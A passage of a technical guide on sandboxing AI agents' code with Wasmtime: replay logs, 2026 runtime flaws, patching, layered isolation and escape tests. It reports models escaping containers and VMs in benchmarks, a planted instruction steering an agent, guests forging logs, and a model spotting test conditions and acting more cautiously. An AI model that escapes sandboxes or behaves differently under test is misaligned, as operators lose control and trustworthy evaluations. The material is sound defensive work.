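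### What a replay can show

If the replay matches, the auditor can step through the calculation and find any faulty line behind the disputed French total. If there is none, the replay still settles the dispute, provided that orders.csv is genuine.

Comparing two logs shows where the runs diverged. Monday's and Tuesday's original runs first differ at entry 1, where Python gets the random value that affects the order of its sets. Once the auditor makes that value the same in both runs, the next difference is the following random value or the rates, and so on.

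A developer can also test whether a corrected program would have acted differently. The log alone may not be enough for this, because the corrected program can make a call that the original never made. *Replayable Financial Agents* says that such unmatched calls need an explicit rule. Suppose the original program called `get_rate` for the pound and the corrected one also needs the Swiss franc. The host can stop, return an error, or fetch the historical rate and mark the result as no longer an exact replay. If the host had supplied all eight rates in a file, the corrected program would read the franc's rate from it, which is another reason to give a job its inputs as files.

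Operators can use the same record to test a new rule. *Faramesh* (2026) applies a changed policy to actions that agents requested in the past, without running the model again or carrying out the actions. A company could check last month's web requests against a stricter allowlist and count how many legitimate jobs it would have blocked.

A matching replay doesn't explain why the model wrote the program, but the record includes the text the model read. An auditor may find that the model read a delivery note containing a planted instruction just before the program changed, which makes the note a likely cause. To test this, the auditor can delete the note and ask the model for the program many times. The test only measures how often the model makes the same change without the note, and the model may have changed since the original run.

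A replay also doesn't show what happened at the other end of a connection. *Proof of Execution* (2026) claims only consistency under the recorded context. The log can prove that the guest sent a request and received the reply "accepted", but not that the service carried out the request or that it didn't reverse the change later.

A log loses most of its value after a sandbox escape because the escaped program can act without calling an import. The log may end suddenly or continue normally. Entries that the host sent to another machine before the escape remain reliable. The auditor should replay a suspicious run inside a disposable virtual machine with no network or credentials, since the same program on the same runtime may escape again. The auditor can also replay it on a patched version of the runtime. If the guest traps where the original run continued, it may have used the flaw that the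 patch fixed.

### Ways the record can fail

A guest program can edit the host's log if the log is kept in a folder the guest can write to, such as `/out`. The host should keep the log outside every folder granted to the guest and write it from a separate process that can add entries but not change existing ones. The guest could also forge an entry if the host copies guest text into the log as plain lines, because the guest can print a line that looks like a log entry. To prevent this, the recorder has to store the length of each piece of guest text or escape its line breaks.

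The guest can also fill the disk by making many logged calls. If one reading of the clock uses 1,000 units of fuel, a budget of a billion units allows a million readings, or about 200 MB of log entries. A limit of 10,000 host calls would limit the log's growth and still be more than enough for the orders program.

**The log contains secrets.** A full recording copies everything the guest read, including any card number in a delivery note. *Chronicle* (2026), which replays agent runs to test changes to the agents' software, removes sensitive values before it writes a record and keeps the structure that the tests check. Removing these values can cause a mismatch in an exact audit, because the replayed program receives different data from the original. The host can avoid this by removing the card numbers from orders.csv before the first run.

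If the data has to stay in the record, the host can encrypt each job's files with a separate key and build the chain from hashes of the encrypted files. Deleting a job's key later makes its files unreadable, but the chain can still be verified. Hashing isn't a safe substitute for encryption when a secret is short. For example, anyone with the log can hash all ten thousand four-digit codes and see which one matches. API keys don't need to be encrypted if the host logs the call to `get_rate` before it adds the key.

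**Upgrading the runtime can change a program's output.** Bytecode Alliance's *wasmtime v45.0.0* (2026) reports that Winch, Wasmtime's simpler and faster compiler, now respects the setting that makes NaN bit patterns uniform. A host using Winch with this setting could therefore get different bytes from the same program after the upgrade. Before upgrading, the operator can replay a few hundred past runs on the new version and investigate any that differ. The old version has to remain available for audits. Because it may have known security flaws, it should run only in the disposable virtual machine.

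**A frozen clock can reveal a test.** Suppose an operator tests an agent with the clock frozen at a date two years ago, then deploys it with a real clock. If the agent's program prints the time twice and gets the same microsecond, or finds orders dated after "today", the model has good evidence that it is in a test. It may then behave more cautiously than it would in real work, which would make it look safer than it is.

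The operator can reduce the difference by using the same clock rule in tests and in real work. For each new program, the host can start the step clock at the current real time and log that time. The clock then advances by minutes between the model's programs, as on an ordinary machine. Other clues that a run is a test may remain, such as a missing network or invented customer names. Replaying the stored programs later adds no clues, because the replay never calls the model.

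## Flaws in the runtimes and how to keep up with them

A WebAssembly sandbox contains code only if the runtime enforces the sandbox's rules correctly, and some writers assume it does. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes running a financial agent's tools in WebAssembly and claims that execution "remains permanently trapped within the WASM sandbox" even if an attacker gets past every other check. The paper also calls it mathematically impossible for sandboxed code to hijack control flow, which means making the program jump somewhere it was not compiled to go.

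These claims are nearly right about the format. No sequence of valid WebAssembly instructions can read outside linear memory or jump to an arbitrary address. But a processor runs the machine code that a compiler makes from those instructions, so the guarantee holds only if the compiler translated them all correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover the host's functions, because the core specification doesn't define what they do. In 2026 Wasmtime's maintainers published flaws in both the compiler and the host functions, and several of them could have let a guest escape the sandbox.

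### The April advisories

On April 9, 2026, Wasmtime's maintainers released fixes for 12 flaws, more than they had ever published at once. They found 11 of these in a three-week search with language models, according to *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026). A group of agents looked for possible errors in the source code and then tried to confirm each one with a working demonstration. The search concentrated on Wasmtime's two compilers, Cranelift and Winch, and on the parts of the runtime where Rust's usual memory checks don't apply.

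| Part of Wasmtime | Advisories | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Winch, the optional compiler | 4 | Critical (9.0 out of 10) |
| Cranelift, the default compiler | 2 | Critical (9.0) |
| Passing text between components | 3 | Moderate (6.9) |
| Reading other values from components | 1 | Moderate (5.6) |
| Reusing memory for a new guest | 1 | Low (2.3) |
| A bug in version 43.0.0 only, which a user reported | 1 | Low |

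Both critical flaws were sandbox escapes, and both needed settings that most hosts don't use. OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) records that the Winch flaw affected only hosts that had chosen that compiler, in versions from 25.0.0. The maintainers had a working demonstration on ARM64, the processor type in recent Macs and many cloud servers. The same mistake was present on x86-64, the Intel and AMD type, but was perhaps impossible to reach there.

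The critical flaw in Cranelift made compiled code check one address and then use another. OSV lists three conditions for it: an ARM64 processor, a guest with a 64-bit memory, and a host that has turned off Wasmtime's protections against Spectre, a family of attacks on processors. Those protections are on by default, but a host also loses them if it stops Wasmtime from using processor faults to detect bad memory accesses.

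The advisory states that Wasmtime accepts 64-bit memories by default, but the comments in *config.rs* describe them as off by default. An operator who doesn't need them should disable them explicitly.

The default settings also limited some of the less serious flaws. One of the text-handling errors could make the host write up to 4 GiB away from the start of a guest's memory. Because Wasmtime normally reserves that much address space, the write would hit an inaccessible page and crash the process. On a host that reserved less and had removed the guard regions, the write could have overwritten the host's data. The Linux distribution NixOS carries an advisory about a January flaw in Cranelift on x86-64, which warns against removing guard pages for the same reason. But guard regions don't protect against every compiler error, and the Winch flaw could reach past them.

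### Why formal verification missed one

Cranelift's lowering rules, which replace operations in the compiler's internal language with processor instructions, have been through formal verification. This method uses mathematical proof to show that a program is correct for every possible input.

Suppose a rule replaces "multiply *x* by 8" with "shift *x* left by three bits", which is faster. A proof tool can show that both give the same result for all 2⁶⁴ values of a 64-bit *x*. If a developer then edits the rule so that it accidentally matches "multiply by 9" as well, the shift gives 8 instead of 9 for *x* = 1. The tool would find this error immediately if somebody ran it on the edited rule, but the old proof covers only the original rule.

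Something similar happened with the critical Cranelift flaw, which entered the lowering rules in Wasmtime 32.0.0. Nobody had updated the formal model to include that version's changes. When the maintainers did, verification flagged the same bug the language models had found. They now plan to run the proofs automatically on every change to the rules.

That would close this gap, but most of April's flaws were in code that the lowering rules don't affect, such as Winch and the text-handling code. Wasmtime's fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs, also had gaps. The fuzzer for text passed between components sent only valid text, and the Bytecode Alliance concedes that a fuzzer for invalid text could conceivably have found all three text-handling flaws. Wasmtime also had no continuous fuzzing of either compiler on ARM64, because the Google service it relies on has no ARM64 machines.

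### The October flaws

In April the maintainers pointed out that neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, the combination that production systems have used most and that gets the most scrutiny. Operators could not conclude from this that x86-64 was free of critical flaws. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for wasmtime in cargo* lists one from 2023, and another came to light six months after the April release.

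On October 19 the maintainers disclosed two flaws in Cranelift, each rated 9.9. One affected every processor type. Cranelift numbers each intermediate value in a function, and those numbers could overflow the space set aside for them. The compiler could then treat one value as another. The error was outside the lowering rules, so proofs about those rules would probably not have caught it. The other flaw, on ARM64 only, could send the guest to the wrong place in the machine code, the kind of hijack that Rashie calls impossible.

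The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) sets out which versions have them:

| Release line | Flaw on all processors | Flaw on ARM64 | First release without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 36 | Affected | Affected | None |
| 36 | Affected up to 36.0.18 | Affected up to 36.0.18 | 36.0.19 |
| 37 to 42 | Affected | Affected | None |
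| 43 to 47 | Not affected | Affected | None |
| 48 | Not affected | Affected up to 48.0.6 | 48.0.7 |
| 49 | Not affected | Affected up to 49.0.3 | 49.0.4 |
| 50 | Not affected | Not affected | 50.0.0 |

An operator on x86-64 who followed the April advice and installed 36.0.7 or 42.0.2 was therefore still running a version with a critical flaw. Version 43.0.0, already out at the time, didn't have the flaw, so the newest line was safe from it for six months before anyone published a warning about the older ones.

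A third critical flaw appeared in the same month. stack.watch's *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime*, a page that collects vulnerability records, rates it 9.4. The flaw let a component that uses asynchronous calls overwrite part of the host's stack, including return addresses. It affected versions from 39.0.0, so an x86-64 host that ran other people's components on a 45.x release could have avoided both 9.9 flaws and still been exposed to this one.

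(The scores in April and October come from different versions of the scoring system, so 9.9 doesn't necessarily mean a worse flaw than 9.0.)

The maintainers reported no attacks using the two 9.9 flaws, and as of October 26 neither was in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. This is mildly reassuring, though a successful escape might leave no evidence.

To use either flaw, an attacker must get their own module compiled, so services that accept modules from customers are most at risk. In the orders job, the only module is the CPython interpreter, which the operator chose and compiled beforehand. Even a program that took over the interpreter could run only code that Cranelift had already translated. An agent that writes Rust and compiles it to WebAssembly lacks this protection, because a planted instruction could lead it to write a module designed to exploit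 the compiler.

### Flaws in the host's functions

Running an interpreter gives much less protection against errors in the host's functions, because ordinary Python code can open files and make directories. Besides the summer's two flaws in read-only grants, stack.watch lists two flaws in Wasmtime's file access and rates both 8.8 for severity.

One flaw, involving symbolic links, let a guest with write access to any folder read and write every file that the host process could, and might have let a guest with read-only access read some of them. The flaw affected macOS and Linux systems without `openat2`, the system call that keeps a path lookup beneath its starting folder. The other, on macOS and FreeBSD, let a guest that could write to a folder move the host's folders into its sandbox. Neither required a compiler error or a bad memory access. For the orders job, which has a writable `/out`,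 both would have been more realistic dangers on a developer's Mac than the flaws rated 9.9.

On Windows, Wasmtime blocks a list of reserved names that refer to devices instead of files, but in 2024 the list turned out to be incomplete, according to CVELogic.

Some of the autumn's flaws weakened the rules that hosts place on web requests. Certain versions let a guest send a request with a wrong or contradictory length, which can make a server that parses requests loosely treat part of it as a separate request that the host never checked. Another flaw let a guest send forbidden headers at the end of a message. A race between two operations let a guest send data to addresses it was only supposed to receive from. A guest with no network access, as in the orders job, can't exploit any of these flaws.

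Limits on fuel and memory can also fail. In versions 47 and 48 and the first release of 49, some kinds of function call could restore fuel that the guest had already used, so a program could run far longer than its budget allowed. Several other flaws let a guest fill the host's memory without triggering the memory cap. According to advice reproduced by NixOS, versions before 42.0.0 gained settings that can prevent a similar flaw from February, but upgrading to one of those versions fixes the problem only if the operator also configures the settings.

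Many of the remaining records describe ways to crash the host process. If each guest has its own process, a crash ends one run and the harness reports a failure, but if fifty customers share a process, one guest can stop all their runs.

### Data left over from an earlier guest

Hosts that start many guests often use Wasmtime's pooling allocator, which reserves memory slots in advance and reuses each slot after its guest finishes. This is fast, but the host depends on Wasmtime to clear and protect the slot correctly every time.

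In April's flaw, one part of Wasmtime skipped resetting the access permissions on a reused memory slot, although the compiled code relied on them. A new guest could then read data the previous guest had left in the slot. This required four unusual settings together: the pooling allocator, no guard region after the memory, a reservation below 4 GiB, and a maximum memory size equal to that reservation. Wasmtime's default settings were safe, as were the pooling allocator's defaults. Ecosyste.ms lists an earlier leak in the same allocator, from 2022, which was rated high.

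Host functions can also leak memory. One flaw published in October exposed three bytes of leftover host memory to the guest for every entry in a directory listing, so listing a folder of a thousand files would reveal about 3,000 bytes. Most of those bytes would be worthless, but if the host process has handled passwords, some could contain parts of them.

Running each guest in a new process prevents leaks through reused slots, because the operating system clears memory before giving it to another process. The host can also keep secrets out of the guest's process. In the orders job, the parent program should fetch the exchange rates and hold the API key, so that a leak from the guest's process can't reveal the key.

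### Side channels in the processor

Spectre attacks can sometimes let a guest learn a secret without reading it directly. A processor predicts which way a branch will go and works ahead before the outcome is known. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched along the way stays in its cache, where later access is faster. By measuring these differences in speed, the guest can work out what the data was. Bounds checks don't prevent this, because the forbidden access happens only in the discarded work.

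Wasmtime's *Security* page describes the runtime's defences against speculative execution attacks as basic. They cover jumps that choose among several targets and function-table lookups for indirect calls, where a misprediction could send the processor somewhere harmful. By default, Wasmtime relies on faults to catch out-of-bounds memory accesses, so ordinary accesses have no bounds comparison for the processor to mispredict. If a host uses explicit comparisons instead, Cranelift adds protection to them. The page says that research on the subject is ongoing and that more defences are expected.

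These defences slow some programs a little, which can tempt an operator to switch them off. The April flaw is a good reason to keep them on. Cranelift never produced the faulty code while they were enabled, so a defence against side channels also happened to prevent a direct escape.

The virtual clocks that make runs repeatable also hide real timing from the guest, and without threads the guest can't build a clock by having one thread count while another works. The orders job has virtual clocks, no threads and no network, so its programs have very few ways to measure time. A service that gives customers real clocks and threads should run each customer's code in a separate process, and put very sensitive customers on separate machines.

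### Evidence from other runtimes

Other runtimes have had such flaws too. In 2021 the cloud company Fastly ran customers' programs in the Lucet runtime, which, like Wasmtime, used Cranelift. Fastly's *Prevent Wasm Compiler Bugs Early* describes a compiler bug that could have let a module reach memory outside its own. In certain cases the compiler wrongly extended a 32-bit number to 64 bits, which could turn a large positive address into a negative one.

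Fastly discovered the bug when routine monitoring picked up odd behavior in a module uploaded by a university researcher, and fixed it before anyone had exploited it. Fastly's *Memory access due to code generation flaw in Cranelift module* gives the period at risk as March 8 to April 22, 2021. The company checked existing modules for signs of an attack, found none, and recompiled every customer's module with the corrected compiler.

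Lucet shared a compiler with Wasmtime, so this evidence is only partly independent. WebAssembly Micro Runtime, a small runtime meant for devices, has a separate codebase. CVELogic lists a 2024 flaw in it, rated 7.8, that let an attacker gain privileges through a prepared file. For a time, wazero, the Go runtime, didn't properly confine file access. An operator who leaves Wasmtime because of its advisories may simply be moving to a runtime that fewer people have examined.

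### More danger, or old flaws removed?

stack.watch counts 62 vulnerabilities in Wasmtime in 2026, against three in 2025 and between three and eight in each of the four years before that. On one reading, Wasmtime has become much more dangerous. On the other, the flaws were there all along and the maintainers are finally clearing them out.

The worst flaws mostly support the second reading. vuln.today, another collector of vulnerability records, dates October's ARM64 flaw to 2020. The critical Winch flaw had been present since version 25, and both of the file-access flaws rated 8.8 affected every supported line. The maintainers found nearly all of April's flaws themselves, with tools that hadn't been good enough a year earlier. The low count for 2025 therefore reflects the limits of the tools available then more than the safety of the software.

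But new code has brought new flaws. Of the 42 records that stack.watch dates between October 2 and November 13, 23 affect only version 46.0.0 or later, many of them in features such as WASI 0.3 and asynchronous components. None of the 23 scores above 6.9, and most would crash the host or exhaust its memory rather than let a guest escape. However, October's critical flaw, which was rated 9.4 and could let a guest escape, was also in asynchronous components, in code that dates from version 39.0.0.

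Some old flaws probably remain, too. April's search found nothing new in its third week, but the April releases still contained October's ARM64 flaw. That flaw was in Cranelift, one of the places the team had searched. The search had reached the limit of its tools and prompts, and better ones will probably find more flaws.

Attackers can use similar tools. They can also compare a patched release with the previous one to see what changed, which is much easier than finding a flaw from scratch. I expect that Wasmtime became safer in 2026 for operators who install fixes within days and more dangerous for those who leave an old version running.

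### Keeping a host patched

**Hosts should stay on a supported release line**, because Wasmtime guarantees security fixes only while a line has support. It supports every twelfth line for two years and the others for two months. On October 26 the supported lines were 36, 48, 49 and 50. Line 24 had lost support on August 20, so hosts still using it got no fix for the October flaws. For the orders job, 48 is a sensible choice because its support should last until about August 2028. On November 13, stack.watch listed further flaws that 48.0.8 fixes, so a host still on 48.0.7 lacked those fixes.

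The operator also has to find every copy of Wasmtime. Python packages, command-line tools and agent frameworks may each include their own version. Operating-system packages can be very old. Debian's *TEMP-0000000-DA2DA0* lists Wasmtime 26.0.1, the version in Debian's stable release, as vulnerable. The Wasmtime project does not issue fixes for that release line.

**The project's own announcements can give much earlier warning than vulnerability databases.** The maintainers usually announce a security release in advance on a public mailing list, giving its date and highest severity but no details. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-02-24* (Crichton, 2026) gave six days' notice, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) gave three, and *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Hickey, 2026) gave one. By contrast, the records that stack.watch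 dates October 29 describe flaws fixed in 48.0.6, which came out before the release of October 19 and 20, so an operator who waited for those records lost at least nine days.

**Decide in advance how fast to act.** The right speed depends on what a flaw allows and whether the host meets its conditions. These times would suit the orders job:

| What the flaw allows | Response |
|---|---|
| Escape or access to other files, and the host meets the conditions | Stop running agents' programs until the fix is in place |
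| The same, but the host doesn't meet the conditions | Install the fix within two days |
| A crash, or use of memory or time beyond the limits | Install the fix within a week |
| Harm only if the host's own code misuses Wasmtime | Check the code, and install the fix with the next regular upgrade |

Tuleap, a tool for managing software projects, shows that keeping up needn't take long. The morning after the April release, Tuleap's developers opened a request to upgrade from 42.0.0 to 42.0.2. They found that the crashes affected their set-up but the two escapes didn't, and closed the request the same day. But 42.0.2 later turned out to contain October's flaw on all processors, so anyone still using it then had to move to a different release line.

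**Switch off what the guest doesn't need.** A feature that the host refuses can't expose its flaws, including those that nobody has found yet.

| Setting | Orders job | Flaws in 2026 that it blocks or limits |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit memories | Off | April's critical flaw in Cranelift |
| Winch | Left out of the build | Four of April's flaws, one of them critical |
| Components and asynchronous calls | Not used, since the interpreter is a plain module | October's flaw rated 9.4, and many crashes |
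| Garbage collection and exceptions | Off, if the interpreter loads without them | Several ways to corrupt memory that Wasmtime manages |
| HTTP and sockets | Not supplied | Flaws in the rules for web requests and addresses |
| Guard regions and Spectre protections | On | Errors in address calculation, and April's critical flaw in Cranelift |

**Stored modules may need recompiling.** If the flaw was in the compiler, machine code that the old version produced still contains the error after the upgrade. Wasmtime's default check compares only major version numbers, so a host that moves from 48.0.6 to 48.0.7 on ARM64 could keep loading an interpreter that 48.0.6 compiled. The operator should delete all stored machine code and recompile the modules, as Fastly did. Putting the full Wasmtime version in each stored file's name makes the host look for a new file after every upgrade.

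Processes that were running before an upgrade keep the old runtime in memory until they restart. Machine snapshots saved before the upgrade bring the old version back each time the host starts one. After an upgrade, the harness should query each running host for its Wasmtime version and send no work to any host still running the old one.

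## Adding outer layers and testing the whole sandbox

Even a fully patched Wasmtime has flaws that nobody has reported yet. If a guest uses one of them to escape, it controls the process in which Wasmtime and the host's functions enforce the rules on folders, web requests and fuel, so those rules stop working. What the guest can do next depends on the layers outside that process.

### What an escaped program can still reach

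Suppose the host for the orders job consists of two programs. A supervisor communicates with the harness, fetches the exchange rates and holds the API key. A worker loads Wasmtime and runs one of the agent's programs.

If the worker runs under the employee's account, an escaped program can read the employee's saved passwords and perhaps the supervisor's memory. Giving the worker its own account, with access only to the interpreter and the job's two folders, makes these attempts fail with permission errors.

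On Linux, a **system-call filter** lets the worker give up most system calls before it starts the guest. The worker gives the kernel a list of the calls it still needs, and the kernel refuses all others until the process ends. A worker that has already opened its folders and loaded a compiled interpreter needs to read and write files, manage memory and exit, but not to start programs or open network connections. The filter also protects the kernel, because a program can't easily exploit a flaw in a call it isn't allowed to make.

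Sandbox products differ widely in how they filter system calls. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) examined five non-WebAssembly products with their default settings. Firecracker's filter allowed 55 system calls and gVisor's allowed 84. The container product and one of the three microVM products had no filter, so an operator can't assume that a microVM includes one.

A container around the worker hides the machine's other files and processes, and a microVM adds another kernel. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers ordinary container separation too weak to rely on alone. The Centre recommends at least a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, with a container inside to remove unnecessary privileges.

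**The machine should hold no secrets**, including those added automatically. Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, normally gives each group of containers a credential for the Kubernetes control interface. Podala Narasimha recommends switching this off for sandboxes that run generated code. Cloud machines can often get temporary credentials from a special local address, so the operator should block that address too.

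**A network rule outside the guest** matters most for the orders job, because the orders file has to be in the sandbox. An escaped program can ignore a rule that the host's functions apply, but it would need a second flaw to get past a firewall outside the microVM. Podala Narasimha proposes a design, without measurements, that refuses all connections in both directions by default and usually gives sandboxes no outside access. An escaped program could then still falsify report.json or print order data for the model to read, but it couldn't send the file to an outsider itself.

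The supervisor still has to accept results from the worker, and an escaped program can write anything into them. The supervisor should therefore limit the length of each message, accept only the fields it expects, and never run anything it receives.

### Why multiplying the odds misleads

Suppose that an attacker has a 2% chance of escaping Wasmtime and, after that, a 5% chance of escaping the microVM around it. (These numbers are invented.) If the two chances are independent, the chance of both is

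0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 50 for Wasmtime alone.

Now suppose that both layers let the guest contact the same package proxy, and that there is a 1% chance of a flaw in the proxy that gives the guest the whole internet. The attacker can then get out through the proxy without breaking either layer. The total chance becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

which is eleven times higher. Adding a third layer that allows the same proxy can't bring the total below 1%. In the Hugging Face case, The Stack reports, the weak point was a proxy of this kind that OpenAI had deliberately let its agents use.

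Ignoring the shared kernel causes a similar error. The separate account, the system-call filter and the container all rely on the host's kernel. Suppose an attacker who has escaped Wasmtime has a 5%, 10% and 5% chance, respectively, of getting past them. Multiplying these by the chance of escaping Wasmtime gives 1 in 200,000. But if there is also a 2% chance that the attacker has one kernel flaw that defeats all three, the overall chance is about 1 in 2,500.

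If the same administrator configures every layer, one mistake can defeat them all without any flaw in the software. For example, if a script copies the employee's whole home directory into the microVM and then grants it to the guest as `/data`, the guest can access the whole directory even though each layer works as configured. Anyone who steals that administrator's password can also change all the layers at once.

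Even layers with nothing in common face the same attacker, so their failures can be correlated. Suppose only one attacker in ten has any chance of escaping, but that one escapes Wasmtime 20% of the time and the microVM 50% of the time. Averaged over all attackers, the chances are still 2% and 5%. But the chance of escaping both is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%, ten times the 0.1% you would get by multiplying the averages.

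This kind of calculation is therefore more useful for choosing layers than for predicting escapes. A firewall on another machine, managed by somebody else, is likely to add more protection than a fourth restriction that relies on the same kernel.

### Tests against capable models

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), built SandboxEscapeBench to test whether models can break out of containers. It has 18 scenarios: four in the software that manages groups of containers, eight in the software that runs each container, and six in the kernel. Each contains a known weakness that the researchers deliberately introduced. The model gets a command line inside the container and instructions to escape, and it succeeds if it reads a particular file outside.

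In AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, each container runs inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities, so a model that escapes the container is still confined. During development, models found four unintended ways out, two of which relied on default login details in the virtual machine. The institute also keeps a private set of scenarios for its own evaluations.

Security experts rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need. AISI estimated that the hardest would take an experienced professional one to two hours. The first models tested had five attempts at each scenario, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. The large models usually solved levels 1 and 2, which consist mainly of configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model solved levels 4 or 5.

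That result lasted about two months, until Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. It had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original, so the improvement doesn't come only from a better model. But an attacker can also buy a larger budget, and many of the original attempts cost only about a dollar.

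The researchers also tried telling the models which weakness was present. Claude Opus 4.5's success on the hard scenarios roughly doubled, while GPT-5's hardly changed. A public security advisory gives an attacker a similar hint, which is another reason to patch quickly.

These figures show that an operator shouldn't assume a known weakness is too difficult for a model to exploit. They don't measure the chance of escape from a well-configured, patched container, because every scenario had a weakness and nobody was monitoring the model.

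Virtual machines have failed too. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Dinaburg (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary Linux virtual machine three times by his count, the last time after he had updated its software. In October, according to iTnews, a researcher used a flaw in the host's Linux kernel to take over the host from inside a Firecracker microVM. The test did not use the extra restrictions that Firecracker's launcher normally applies.

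The outer layers therefore need patches as promptly as Wasmtime does, and some products are slow to supply them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that one product's default version of Firecracker for self-hosting customers was 399 days old. The operator has to check the version of Firecracker inside the product as well as the version of the product itself.

None of these tests covered a WebAssembly runtime, and there seems to be no published result for one. The closest is AgentEscapeBench, another test of whether models can escape sandboxes. The model prepares an escape in one virtual machine, and the benchmark then runs the result in a new one to confirm that the escape works. Its code includes a set of tests for Wasmtime, but AgentEscapeBench's *Sandbox Families* lists them as disabled because the developers haven't yet confirmed that the checks can recognise a real escape.

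The missing result isn't evidence that WebAssembly is safer. Language models found most of April's flaws in Wasmtime, though searching source code is a different task from escaping a running sandbox. An operator should assume that a capable model might eventually escape Wasmtime too.

### A score for each layer

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* presents an open scheme for comparing sandboxes. It gives separate scores for seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over harmful actions, and logging. Each layer gets 0 to 4 for how hard it is to bypass and 0 to 3 for how finely the operator can control it. The hosting service E2B, which uses Firecracker, gets 4 for the strength of its isolation but only 1 for credentials, because programs inside can read them.

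The separate scores help expose the common mistake of putting real passwords in a strong virtual machine with an open network. They are less useful for combining products. Under the scheme, operators take the higher score at each layer, so adding a product called Warden raises E2B's credential score from 1 to 2. But if the operator leaves the same password in E2B's environment variables, the program can still read it. The higher score is correct only if every route to the password goes through the stronger control. The rule also gives one strong layer the same score as two independent ones, and it doesn't account for anything the layers share.

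WebAssembly is hard to place on the strength scale. A score of 2 means that software enforces the limit, and 4 means that the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox. A 2 is more realistic for a guest without a network import, even though it seems to meet the definition of a 4, because code that escapes Wasmtime can use the network unless an outer layer blocks it. A microVM gets a 4 for isolation, even though two kinds of virtual machine failed in 2026.

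TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* praises the strength scale but points out that the scheme has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and that its logging score doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. It also notes that most scores come from product documentation rather than tests. The article's author is the chief executive of Coder, which sells software for running development environments, but the criticisms are easy to check against the scheme. georgebuilds labels the scheme's first version as pending community review.

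For now, the seven layers make a good checklist for an operator's own tests. It should be used with Andronchik and Lokhmakov's rule that an inconclusive result counts as neither a pass nor a failure. They also refuse to combine their measurements into one score, since operators face different threats.

### Attempts that must fail

The operator should test the limits by trying to exceed them. Finding a firewall rule in a settings file doesn't show that the firewall is using it. A test can also pass for the wrong reason, such as a typo that stops the test program before it tries to exceed the limit.

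AgentEscapeBench deals with this by pairing most of its sandboxes with a deliberately open version. If a test can't detect an escape from the open version, its result for the real one is uninformative. The same method works for the orders job, with invented data on a separate test machine.

| The program tries to | Result that passes | Check that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Read a marker file beside the job's folders | An error, and no marker text in any output | It reads the file when the host grants the parent folder |
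| Change orders.csv | An error, and the file's hash stays the same | It changes the file when `/data` is writable |
| Contact a test server that the company owns | An error, and no connection or name lookup in the firewall's log | An ordinary program outside the sandbox reaches the server |
| Use 200 MiB of memory | `MemoryError` | It succeeds with a cap of 512 MiB |
| Loop forever | An out-of-fuel error on every run | With fuel metering off, the ten-second timer stops it |
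| Call a test host function that never returns | The supervisor kills the worker after ten seconds | The run finishes when the function returns after one second |
| See the real time | Every reading follows the virtual clock | It sees today's date when the host supplies a real clock |

The last attempt needs some care, because a program can learn the time without reading a clock. Suppose the host starts the virtual clock at 1 January 2001 and the guest runs this:

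```python
import os, time
open("/out/test", "w").close()
print(time.time(), os.stat("/out/test").st_mtime)
```

Both numbers should be close to 978,307,200, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to that date. But if `/out` is an ordinary folder, the second number will be the file's real timestamp, about 1.79 billion. The orders job would fail this test with the folders it has used so far. The operator can switch `/out` to an in-memory filesystem, or record the leak as a known exception if no program depends on file dates.

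These tests don't test the outer layers, because Wasmtime stops most of the attempts first. To check those layers as if Wasmtime had already failed, the operator can build a test version of the worker that applies the usual account and filter, then makes the attempts directly as native code. It should try to read the employee's home directory, find a fake API key held by the supervisor, start another program and contact the test server, and all four attempts should fail.

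The operator should then turn off the system-call filter and repeat the network attempt. If the connection now succeeds, only the filter was blocking it and the firewall isn't working, which a test with all the layers on would not have shown.

ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* describes a tool that can do part of this work by reporting which of the machine's resources it can reach from inside a sandbox. It runs as an ordinary command, so it is better suited to testing the container or microVM around Wasmtime than the guest itself. ControlPlane warns that the tool doesn't yet handle agents that intercept and rewrite its output. The operator should therefore start it directly rather than through the agent, and compare its report with logs from outside the sandbox.

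### Runs that must match

The next test checks repeatability. The host runs the orders program with fixed inputs, seed and starting time, then runs it again in a new sandbox. The hashes of report.json, the printed text and the log of host calls must match between the two runs. The log can reveal a difference that did not affect this report, such as an extra clock reading.

The operator also needs to confirm that the comparison can fail by changing the seed, which should change the checked rows and therefore the hash. If the hash stays the same, the test may be comparing an old file with itself.

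Two matching runs on an idle machine are weak evidence that later runs will match, because some differences appear only when the machine is busy. The operator should repeat the test while other jobs use most of the processor and memory, and on each type of processor the company uses. If a difference affects one run in a hundred, about 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it. If the timer or a memory shortage stops a run, that run doesn't count as a match, and the operator should find the cause and run the test again.

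The full set of tests is short enough to run after every change to Wasmtime, the interpreter, the host's functions or the machine image. Passing it shows that the known limits work in this version, but someone may still find a new way around them, so the operator also needs to practise stopping a sandbox.

### A drill for stopping and discarding a sandbox

For the drill, the operator runs a harmless program that writes a marker file, prints a fake password and then loops. The fake password should trigger an alarm, and these steps should follow:

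1. The harness stops the agent's loop and rejects any report from the job.
2. The firewall cuts off the microVM completely.
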